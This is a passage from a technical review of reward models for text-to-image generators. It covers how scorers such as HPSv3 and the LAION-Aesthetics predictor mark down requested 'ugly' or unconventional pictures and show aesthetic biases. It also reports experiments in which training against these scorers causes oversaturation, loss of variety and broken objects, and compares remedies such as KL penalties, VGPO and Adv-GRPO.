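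Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A language model then chose the picture that better matched the rewritten prompt, and the success rate is how often it chose the one made from that prompt. A separate judging model scored the pictures on each requested trait. The researchers also scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the original caption, so this score indicates how conventionally attractive a picture is. The scores below for ordinary pictures are calculated from the drops the researchers report.

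| Generator | HPSv3, original caption | HPSv3, "ugly" prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| PrefFlux | 13.0 | 10.2 | 60% |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72% |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
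| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

DanceFlux is the clearest case of a generator overriding the request. Its "ugly" pictures scored higher than Flux Dev's ordinary ones, and in 64% of cases the judge did not find that the new prompt produced a better match. Playground also succeeded significantly less often than SDXL, which Guo and colleagues treat as its base model.

But preference training did not always have this effect. PrefFlux, another preference-tuned version of Flux, succeeded slightly more often than Flux Dev. Flux Krea, also preference-tuned, did best in the Flux family. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because it started from a less processed version of Flux and its training was lighter or aimed at a less general taste.

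The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore succeeded on 68.7% of prompts and the untuned version on 70.7%, a difference of about six prompts in 300. Guo and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which one version succeeded and the other failed, and got p = 0.57, so the difference could easily be chance. They describe the test as one-sided, but 0.57 is probably a two-sided value, because a one-sided test for a lower success rate would give a value below 0.5 here. The difference isn't significant in either case.

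Yet the PickScore version's "ugly" pictures were far more attractive by HPSv3's measure, at 10.7 against 6.5, and the judging model also scored them as more conventional, with both differences highly significant. The results are compatible because the success rate compares two pictures from the same generator and counts even a small advantage. A generator asked for deep gloom can pass by making its picture slightly darker, even if the picture is still quite attractive. Tuning on PickScore seems to have weakened the generator's response to such requests without eliminating it.

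Nano Banana shows that a generator can make attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request. Its ordinary pictures scored about as high as Flux Dev's, and its success rate was 99%. What Google did differently is unknown, so the result doesn't show which training method avoids the problem.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the Flux models' only difficulty was starting an ugly picture. They gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea successful "ugly" pictures from Nano Banana to rework, together with the original prompts. Both models made the pictures more conventional, even though the pictures already matched the prompts. The HPSv3 score rose by 3.13 points with DanceFlux and by 2.18 with Flux Krea, the Flux model that followed instructions best.

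#### How the scorers judged the same pairs

Guo and colleagues gave the reward models the prompt that asked for the "ugly" picture and had them choose between that picture and the ordinary one. They counted the language model's choice as correct and left out ties.

| Scorer | Agreement with the language model |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% |
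| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (the first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

In one pair, the prompt asked for the noisy, badly lit picture described above. HPSv3 scored the requested picture 0.17 and the ordinary one 11.56.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for predicting human choices, where HPSv3 was the most accurate of these models and ImageReward did much worse. Both rankings can be right, because people seldom ask for ugly pictures, so a scorer can ignore such requests and still predict most choices in an ordinary test set. Guo and colleagues also point out that HPSv3 was trained only on pairs that judges strongly agreed about, which left out the cases where unconventional tastes would show.

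Using a language model as the standard is a weakness. A second language model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with it only 85.3% of the time, so small differences between scorers mean little. But this disagreement is too small to explain the gap between HPSv3 and the models without preference training.

### Paintings

Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score artworks. A vision-language model first wrote a factual caption for each one, so that the score would not depend on understanding the work's deeper meaning. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* got 1.73, while typical high-scoring AI images get 10 to 15. Three less famous paintings scored below zero.

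The low score for *The Scream* is typical for a painting. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS art dataset, and the average was 5.86, close to the score for *The Scream*. HPSv3 may score it low mainly because it is a painting, and not because of its distorted face or its despair. That would fit with how Ma and colleagues built HPSv3's training data, where they used photographs to mark the upper end of quality.

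Guo and colleagues anticipate the objection that paintings differ too much from the images these scorers were made for, and answer that low scores will discourage generators from producing such styles whatever the cause. How far this holds depends on the training method. Flow-GRPO scores each picture relative to its group, so a fixed penalty for paintings cancels out if the prompt asks for an oil painting and every picture in the group is one. If some pictures look more like paintings than others, the penalty makes training favour the ones that look least like what the user asked for.

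### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor doesn't receive a prompt, so it can only reward looks in general. Developers have used it to choose training images and to evaluate generators. In 2025, the company Krea reported that the predictor was highly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. All four are common in professional portraits, so they may reflect a single bias.

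Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor on a much larger scale. They began with about 1.2 billion captioned web images that it had scored at 4.5 or more. About 625,000 of these scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high quality". To find out which words were unusually common in the captions of this top group, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

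PMI = log[ P(word and top group) / (P(word) · P(top group)) ]

The PMI is zero if a word appears in the top group as often as chance would predict, and positive if it appears more often. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to reach the top group, while those whose captions mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to. Some counts are tiny. Only 26 captions in the top group contained a form of "Latino", compared with 15,706 for "woman" or "women".

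This supports Krea's observation about women, but it doesn't isolate gender from other properties of the image. Images whose captions mention women may more often be studio portraits, and the predictor could be responding to the lighting. Editing the same portrait to show a man, as Guo and colleagues edited expressions, would separate the two explanations.

Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. They conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. The departments suggest that the kind of object matters at least as much:

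| Museum department | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 of 6,685 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 of 37,709 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 of 30,011 |

European sculpture scored almost the same as African, American and Oceanian art, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest. A preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects would explain most of this, a possibility Taylor and colleagues mention. Filtering by score can still have a cultural effect, because a cutoff of 6.5 removes every African, Islamic and Egyptian work in the collection.

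Their third collection, 81,444 mostly modern artworks from the website WikiArt, avoids much of this problem because it consists largely of paintings. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored at least 6.5. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic Paris street scenes, and to one of 762 by Pablo Picasso. No abstract painting scored 6 or higher. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

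They also traced the sources of the scoring model's training images. About 60% were photographs from an English-language competition website. Another 34% were AI-generated images that volunteers had rated, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The rest came from a little-known set called LAION-Logos, rated by 18 people. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the network and the mix of data largely by judging the results by his own taste.

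Photographers in the competitions voted on how good a picture was for a given theme, and pictures on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor's training treated these votes as ratings on one absolute scale, so a good photograph of something frightening could count as worse because of its theme.

### When marking down ugliness is correct

Guo and colleagues say that these scores are not a technical failure, since the scorers do what their developers trained them to do. When a prompt doesn't mention style, a scorer of general preference should mark down blur and muddy colours, because most people dislike them. Someone who types "a cat on a sofa" almost certainly doesn't want a noisy picture with warped furniture, and a scorer that didn't penalise one would be useless for training.

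The defence also partly covers the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. The predictor never receives the request, so it can't take it into account, and the responsibility lies with developers who use it where the request matters. But the general taste it has learned is still that of particular people at a particular time. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* compares aesthetic rewards to the official Paris Salon and points out that the art establishment at first rejected Impressionism and Cubism.

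When a prompt explicitly asks for an angry face, a happy one is wrong, and HPSv3 should score it lower. HPSv3 receives the prompt, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that the guidelines for HPSv3's human judges covered prompt faithfulness as well as aesthetic quality. HPSv2's labellers were instructed to put attractiveness first, so a low score for a requested blur may accurately reflect their instructions, but it still works against the user.

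Guo and colleagues took the correct answer from the prompt or from a language model, not from people's choices, so even for explicit requests their test doesn't show whether HPSv3 mispredicts what people prefer. If most people who saw the prompt "an angry face" still picked a happy one, HPSv3 would be predicting preferences correctly, and the fault would lie in using strangers' preferences as the training target. Researchers could find out by showing the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who didn't. PickScore was trained on the choices of users who judged pictures they had requested, and it chose the requested picture far more often than HPSv3 did. That may be because those users cared about getting what they asked for, but PickScore also started from CLIP, which does even better on this test without any preference training.

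## Training experiments: what happens to images as the score rises

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for three different outcomes of training a generator against a scorer. The generator may overdo a style that viewers like in moderation, such as strong colour. It may lose variety, so that different prompts produce much the same face or lighting. Or it may draw misshapen objects, such as a tennis racket with a warped frame. Each can happen without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

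### One generator trained on four targets

The most useful comparison comes from Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. They tuned Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that can both interpret and draw pictures. Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model. It builds a picture from small coded pieces, one after another, much as a language model writes words. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies on four targets:

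- HPS, the human-preference scorer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, which rewards a picture for containing the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

The researchers tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps. The copy trained on HPS scored higher on HPS and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, but lower on the detector and ORM. The copies trained on the detector or ORM improved on their own targets but got worse on HPS, LAION-Aesthetics and DeQA, another image-quality score. Training on the combined target produced steadier and more moderate gains.

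PickScore showed no consistent rise in any run. Like HPS, it predicts human choices, so it should have risen if training on HPS had produced pictures that people generally prefer. Some of the gain in HPS was probably specific to that scorer.

Hong and colleagues treat the mismatch between scores as a direct sign of reward hacking. That seems too strong for the detector run. The pictures became less attractive, but the gain was real because they showed the requested objects more reliably, which is what the detector was meant to measure.

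The curves for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because the metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards. The researchers don't say whether the HPS score itself collapsed too. If it did, training had become unstable, but if it kept rising while the other metrics fell, that would be a clear case of reward hacking.

### Colour, detail and style

The HPS-trained copy produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that they looked unrealistic. Adding the detector to the target didn't fix this. The copies trained on the detector or ORM alone produced simpler scenes centred on the requested object. All the copies started from the same generator and used the same training set, so the strong colour most likely came from HPS rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

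Fast generators show the same tendency. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, trained generators that make a picture in four steps. Their training objective penalised changes to the original weights, but training with a single scorer still produced oversaturated pictures.

Some earlier runs overdid fine detail instead, such as the noisy ReFL and DRaFT runs that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor would have been an unreliable warning of this problem, because its average score on real users' prompts rose from 5.78 before tuning to 5.85 after ReFL but fell to 5.65 after DRaFT.

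A generator's style can also drift during training. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their own latent-image scorer as the reward, using a faster version of Flow-GRPO. By step 780, the generator strongly tended towards anime or illustration whenever the prompt didn't ask for a realistic picture.

They also tracked PickScore, which was not used in training. It rose with the training score at first, then stalled or declined while the training score levelled off or fluctuated. True liking follows a similar path in the saturation example. But PickScore is also only a scorer, so it may not show accurately when people would start to dislike the pictures.

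The evidence that viewers like these styles in moderation therefore still comes mainly from the older experiments with colour in photographs. None of the training studies reports asking people to compare pictures from successive stages of one run. This would be easy, because developers routinely save copies of a generator during training. If viewers preferred pictures from step 300 to those made before training or at step 1,200, the run would have passed the point where a stronger style makes pictures more appealing.

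### Broken objects

Hong and colleagues found structural errors under all four targets, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They conclude that current scorers share a weakness that lets a generator earn a high score without drawing coherent objects.

This doesn't show that the training caused the errors. A small generator such as Janus-Pro may well have drawn many warped rackets before training. The researchers report no human count of errors before and after training, and their main set of example pictures includes none from the untrained model. An automatic artifact score they tracked did not rise meaningfully in any of the runs, which suggests that training failed to remove errors.

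#### Whether scorers penalise the errors

A separate test of the blind spot used 202 pairs of pictures, each pair sharing a prompt. People had marked one picture in each pair as free of artifacts, while the other contained them. A scorer earned one point for ranking the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Damaged picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
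| LAION-Aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would favour the clean picture in about 101 pairs, give or take 7, so HPS did no better than chance. For a bird above a pair of scissors, HPS scored the clean picture 0.280 and the damaged one 0.299. LAION-Aesthetics did worse than guessing, by a wider margin than chance would usually produce. The damaged pictures may also have been more elaborate, but the test can't show this because the two pictures in a pair differ in many ways.

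The detector, ORM and UnifiedReward failed differently, mostly by giving both pictures the same score. When UnifiedReward did prefer one, it chose the clean picture 86 times out of 110 (78%). In group-based training, pictures with equal scores provide no training signal, so a scorer like this wouldn't train the generator to draw broken objects but would often fail to discourage them.

Training on a scorer that ignores errors can still make errors more common, as in the earlier example with saturation and hands. If HPS gives busy scenes higher scores, and busy scenes contain more broken objects, training on HPS could produce more broken objects even though HPS doesn't reward them directly. The researchers didn't measure that link in these runs.

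#### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built to fill the gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and calculates

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

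The researchers used about 200 pictures labelled as damaged or clean to improve the question they put to the vision-language model, without retraining the model itself. An automatic procedure found pictures the model misjudged with the current question, analysed the mistakes, wrote new versions of the question and kept the best ones. The final wording directs the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

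ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 may be overstated, because the researchers don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the pictures they used to improve the question. Even if that figure is right, ArtifactReward ranked the damaged picture higher in 39 pairs, so enough training against it could presumably exploit its errors too.

#### Repeated objects in fast generators

Luo and colleagues point to repeated text and objects in the background as another kind of error. Their examples are published images from two earlier methods, RG-LCM and Diff-Instruct++. Both methods train a fast generator to imitate a slower one while also raising a preference score.

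They suspect reward hacking because, when they ran Diff-Instruct++ themselves, the updates that raised the score were much larger than those that kept the fast generator close to the slow one. Both methods also collapsed and produced unusable pictures when HPSv2.1 replaced the earlier scorer.

Repeating an object could raise a score that measures how well a picture matches its prompt. If one alpaca makes a picture match the phrase "an alpaca" better, a few more in the background may help further. But the examples are a handful of selected pictures, and fast generators can make errors even without preference training. Training the same fast generator with and without the scorer, and counting repeated objects in both, would show how much the scorer contributes to the repetition.

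### Whether the pictures became more realistic

Hong and colleagues also tested their trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world. For "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, the picture should show mooncakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored each picture for realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with what the prompt called for. The table shows the results for the Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

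| Model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, untrained | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion, HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

("Untrained" here means without the added reinforcement learning.)

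GPT-4o rated both models' pictures as more realistic but less attractive when ArtifactReward was added to HPS. The researchers attribute the loss of attractiveness to less exaggerated colour. This is fairly direct evidence that some of the appeal HPS training adds to a picture comes with a loss of realism.

Surprisingly, HPS training alone raised the small model's realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and its consistency from 0.24 to 0.30, despite the oversaturated colours and merged bodies in the examples. In the large model, the same training lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly lowered consistency. ArtifactReward helped both models, but HPS alone had opposite effects on them, so the researchers' description of the large model's results as mirroring the small one's is only partly right.

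The different starting points may explain this. The small model's pictures were so poor that training on any of the four targets raised their realism, even the object detector, which took it to 0.41. Clearer subjects and better lighting could make a crude picture more convincing, even if the colours became too strong. Training had less room to improve the large model's pictures and more room to harm them. The detector also lowered realism in the large model, but ORM and the combined target raised it, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably reduce realism.

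This remains a guess because there are only two model sizes and no measure of how much results vary between runs. The benchmark results also omit which step of the HPS run the tested model came from, which matters because that run's metrics collapsed after step 1,200.

#### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o, the judge, evidently distinguished between aesthetics and realism. Under HPS training, the large model's aesthetic score rose by 0.10 while its realism score fell by 0.07, which counts against the possibility that GPT-4o gave attractive images high marks for everything.

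The automatic measures disagree, however. During HPS training of the small model, the detector and ORM scores for how well pictures matched their prompts fell, while GPT-4o's consistency ratings on WISE rose. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, the score for matching the text barely changed, from 0.506 before training to 0.507 after. Measures of beauty also conflict. Training on the detector lowered the LAION-Aesthetics score but raised GPT-4o's rating of attractiveness from 0.38 to 0.44. The benchmarks use different prompts and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

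A third benchmark, EvalAlign, tests how accurately pictures match reality or the meaning of the prompt. HPS training lowered that score in both models, from 0.764 to 0.757 in the small one and from 0.869 to 0.854 in the large one. These drops are more consistent with the visible damage than the small model's rise in realism on WISE, but they are tiny.

ArtifactReward improved the HPS-trained models' realism on WISE and their scores on EvalAlign by much larger margins, at both sizes. It probably did help, but ArtifactReward and the judges on all three benchmarks are large models that interpret images, and they may overlook the same errors. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models' pictures. People could mark every broken object they find in a few hundred pairs of pictures from before and after HPS training, which would be more informative than another automatic benchmark.

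### Loss of variety

The evidence for lost variety is more systematic. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "preference mode collapse" to mean that a generator comes to produce only a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. They used several methods to tune FLUX.1 Dev, an open flow-matching generator, against HPSv2.1, and measured how varied its pictures were before and after.

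Their test has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- For faces, the prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, v, and the researchers average the similarity over all pairs:

 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ cos(v_i, v_j)

For faces, a higher value means that they look more alike. For style, the prompts name 27 kinds of art, such as Rococo and Pointillism. A program finds the real painting closest in style to each generated picture, estimates how much of a large collection the generator could eventually match, and divides this by the same estimate for real paintings. For layout, the generator makes several pictures from one prompt, such as "three boats", and the measure is higher when the objects appear in different places. For tone, the prompts ask for different levels of saturation,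 brightness and contrast, and the measure is the sum of the three properties' standard deviations across the pictures.

The results for tuning on HPSv2.1 alone were:

| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
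| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the score and reduced all four kinds of variety. Under Flow-GRPO, style coverage fell by three quarters and tonal variety by 59%. Flow-GRPO lost much more variety than DanceGRPO at nearly the same score, so the final score alone doesn't determine how much variety remains. The training settings probably matter too. Chen and colleagues took their Flow-GRPO settings from a setup designed for PickScore, and different settings might have preserved more variety.

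SRPO, another tuning method, improved on three of the four measures, but its HPSv2.1 score ended up below that of the untuned generator. It ran for its recommended 20 steps, compared with 300 for the other two methods. The result therefore doesn't show that SRPO can raise this score without losing variety.

Tuning on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together raised HPSv2.1 less than tuning on HPSv2.1 alone, and usually caused smaller losses. Flow-GRPO's style coverage, for example, was 0.133 instead of 0.044. Chen and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which gave them a reason to choose tests on which existing methods do badly.

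#### What the measures include

Most of these prompts explicitly ask for something different each time, so a generator that draws the same bright scene for "low key" lighting as for "neon colors" has both lost variety and stopped following the prompt. On GenEval, which checks whether pictures show the requested objects and their properties, FLUX's score fell from 0.663 to 0.522 with DanceGRPO and to 0.517 with Flow-GRPO. The tuned generators also failed to draw well-known characters such as Iron Man.

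Layout is the exception, because it compares pictures made from the same prompt. However, counting errors can look like variety. If one picture has two boats and another has three, the unmatched boat lowers the measured similarity. More counting errors after tuning would tend to raise the layout score, so they are unlikely to explain its fall.

People could also see the difference. The researchers prepared 80 sets of pictures and asked 20 evaluators which of five generators best showed the requested variety and avoided repetition. Random choices would give each generator 20%. For tone, the evaluators chose untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

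This comes close to the experiment that would show people whole pages of pictures to test whether they tire of a preference-tuned generator. But the evaluators judged how varied the collections were, not which one they liked better. Someone could notice that every face looks alike and still prefer those pictures.

#### Other signs of narrowing

Liu and colleagues noticed that their scorer tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. Late in training, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any. Together with the drift towards anime, this narrows the range of images a user gets from an open-ended prompt. The researchers illustrate both patterns with selected examples and don't report how often either occurred.

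FID, a measure of statistical realism for which lower is better, gives less specific evidence. When Luo and colleagues reproduced the two earlier methods for fast generators, HPSv2.1 rose from 30.2 for the original generator to 31.4 with RG-LCM and 31.8 with Diff-Instruct++ (they report it on a scale 100 times larger), while FID worsened from 29.1 to 52.0 and 55.5. Using only four steps doesn't explain this, because another four-step generator, Hyper-SD, had an FID of 30.3. But FID worsens both when pictures become less varied and when they all shift in the same direction, so oversaturation alone could account for part of the change.

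#### Why a better scorer may not restore variety

In the first saturation example, training moves the average and leaves the spread unchanged. The spread shrinks if the scorer instead matches viewers' true liking, which has a peak:

r(s) = 0.405 · (s − s²/2)

The tuned distribution at β = 0.1 is then proportional to

exp(−s²/2) · exp(4.05s − 4.05s²/2) = exp(4.05s − 5.05s²/2)

After training, saturation follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1/5.05, or about 0.20, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44 even though the scorer makes no errors. Very dull and very vivid pictures become rarer because viewers like them less and the score doesn't reward having both.

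So narrowing can happen without reward hacking. Structural errors should become less common if a scorer learns to recognise them, and oversaturation should decrease if the score drops at the point where viewers start to like the images less. But variety is a property of a set of pictures, so a reward that scores each picture separately can't measure it, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

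## Training experiments: attempts to keep quality while raising the score

Researchers have tried to prevent reward hacking by limiting how much training changes the generator, changing the reward, or using the same reward more cautiously. Most of these remedies beat the training methods their developers compared them with. It is often harder to tell whether they also beat the untuned generator, because many of the tests use scorers similar to the one used in training.

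### Limiting how far the generator moves

The KL penalty should keep training from producing pictures so unusual that the scorer is unreliable. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* how Flow-GRPO changed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. The training targets were drawing the requested objects, spelling the requested words, and raising PickScore. The last three columns show automatic scores on a separate set of prompts, from three scorers that were not training targets.

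| Training target | KL penalty | Score on target | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | LAION-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | – | 0.63 objects, 0.59 spelling, 21.72 PickScore | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Objects | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Spelling | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Spelling | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
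| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

For objects and spelling, the penalty prevented most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. For PickScore it made little difference, and the other scores rose with or without it. But these scorers rate one picture at a time, so they can't detect when pictures converge on a single style, as Flow-GRPO's developers saw when they trained on PickScore without the penalty.

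Mao and colleagues got a much worse result from the penalty. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without it, but only to 21.84 with it. Spelling accuracy reached 0.91 without the penalty and 0.80 with it. They explain that a large β restricts learning, while a small one fails to prevent reward hacking. Shao and colleagues' PickScore run kept 94% of its gain with the penalty on, which suggests that this dilemma is avoidable. The two groups may have used penalties of different strength. Mao and colleagues' formula also measures the distance from a recent version of the generator instead of from the reference model. That may be a slip in notation, but such a penalty would slow the generator's drift without tying it to its starting point.

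#### VGPO

Shao and colleagues' own method, value-anchored group policy optimization (VGPO), aims to preserve quality even without a penalty. It changes how training assigns credit:

1. After each random denoising step, the generator predicts the finished picture in one jump, and the reward model scores the prediction.
2. The program adds the scores from that step and all later ones, counting later ones less. The total, Q, estimates the value of the step.
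3. Steps with a higher Q than the rest of the same picture's steps get a larger weight, ω.
4. The program compares Q across the group of pictures to calculate the advantage.

The formula for the advantage is:

A = ω · [(1 + α) · Q − mean(Q)] / std(Q), with α = k · std(Q)

Here k is a constant that the developer chooses. Substituting α gives:

A = ω · [(Q − mean(Q)) / std(Q) + k · Q]

The first term is the usual comparison within the group. The second depends on the score itself, so training still has a signal when every picture in a group scores the same. Shao and colleagues also criticize the usual formula for turning trivial score differences into large advantages. Their version doesn't remove that problem because it keeps the usual term in full.

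VGPO reduces the damage to quality but doesn't replace the penalty. Without the penalty, VGPO did better than Flow-GRPO on requested objects, with an accuracy of 0.97 and a DeQA score of 3.45, compared with Flow-GRPO's 2.77. But the untuned generator had a DeQA score of 4.07, and Flow-GRPO with the penalty reached 4.01. Flow-GRPO with the penalty also beat penalty-free VGPO on the other four measures of quality and preference.

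Both parts of the method seem to help. In the spelling task without the penalty, the DeQA score was 3.66 for Flow-GRPO, 3.86 with the step-by-step values, 3.88 with the new advantage formula and 3.98 with both. All of these results come from automatic scorers, not from people.

### Changing the reward

Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward adds a scorer for something existing scorers miss. Other remedies keep training the reward model, balance several scorers, or replace scores with comparisons.

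#### Comparing outputs with reference pictures

An ordinary reward model stays fixed while the generator learns to exploit it. In Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, the reward model changes too. With PickScore as the starting reward, training works like this:

1. Stable Diffusion 3 makes 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. PickScore scores them and a set of reference pictures.
3. If the generated pictures score higher on average than the references, the program takes this as a sign of possible reward hacking. It then retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references high and the generated pictures low.
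4. The generator trains on the updated scores, using the same group comparison as Flow-GRPO.

The retraining minimises

−E[ln R(x_ref)] − E[ln(1 − R(x_gen))]

where R is the reward, x_ref a reference picture and x_gen a generated one. If the generator has learned to oversaturate its pictures and the references are less saturated, PickScore learns to mark strong saturation down.

Adv-GRPO ended with nearly the same PickScore as Flow-GRPO, 22.78 compared with 22.82. Mao and colleagues also had 12 experts compare pairs of images, with three experts judging each pair and 100 prompts used to compare any two methods. The experts chose separately for aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality, which covered structural coherence and freedom from artifacts. They preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO on quality 70% of the time.

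When people compared Adv-GRPO's pictures with those of the untuned generator, Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of the comparisons on aesthetics but tended to lose on quality. Even with the remedy, training on PickScore made the pictures more attractive but less well made. This is unusually direct evidence that aesthetics and quality can move in opposite directions.

Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a vision network that wasn't trained on human preferences. They kept the network fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell reference pictures from generated ones. The classifier judges the whole picture and a random selection of small patches, and the reward weights the two judgments 7 to 3. This version beat the untuned generator on all three questions, winning 72.4% of comparisons on aesthetics. It also won 93.5% of quality comparisons against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore.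 On automatic checks, spelling accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the score for requested objects rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

When Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the generator directly on reference pictures, the experts preferred the DINOv2 version to the fine-tuned one more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality, so the gain doesn't come merely from having good examples. The method also didn't need many examples, since 200 references gave the same similarity to the reference pictures as 1,000.

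But another generator, Qwen-Image, made the reference images, so the reward measures resemblance to Qwen-Image's output. If Qwen-Image draws a kind of object wrongly, nothing trains the classifier to penalise the same mistake. Mao and colleagues also count "richer color saturation" among the improvements from the DINOv2 reward, so it doesn't necessarily restrain the features that win comparisons. With anime pictures as references, the same method turned Stable Diffusion 3 into an anime generator. Photographs would be better references for realism.

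#### Balancing several scorers

Developers who train on several scorers usually add the scores together with fixed weights, so a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. Ba and colleagues instead use Pareto dominance, where one picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. A picture with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 dominates one with 0.7 and 0.7, but neither dominates one with 0.9 and 0.5. For each prompt, the pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier.

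They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four scorers: CLIP, HPS, and two that they classify as strong, ICT and HP. Training has four parts:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and the program finds their frontier.
2. During training, the program matches the scores of dominated pictures to scores on the frontier so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. It then passes gradients back through the last two denoising steps to reduce the distance.
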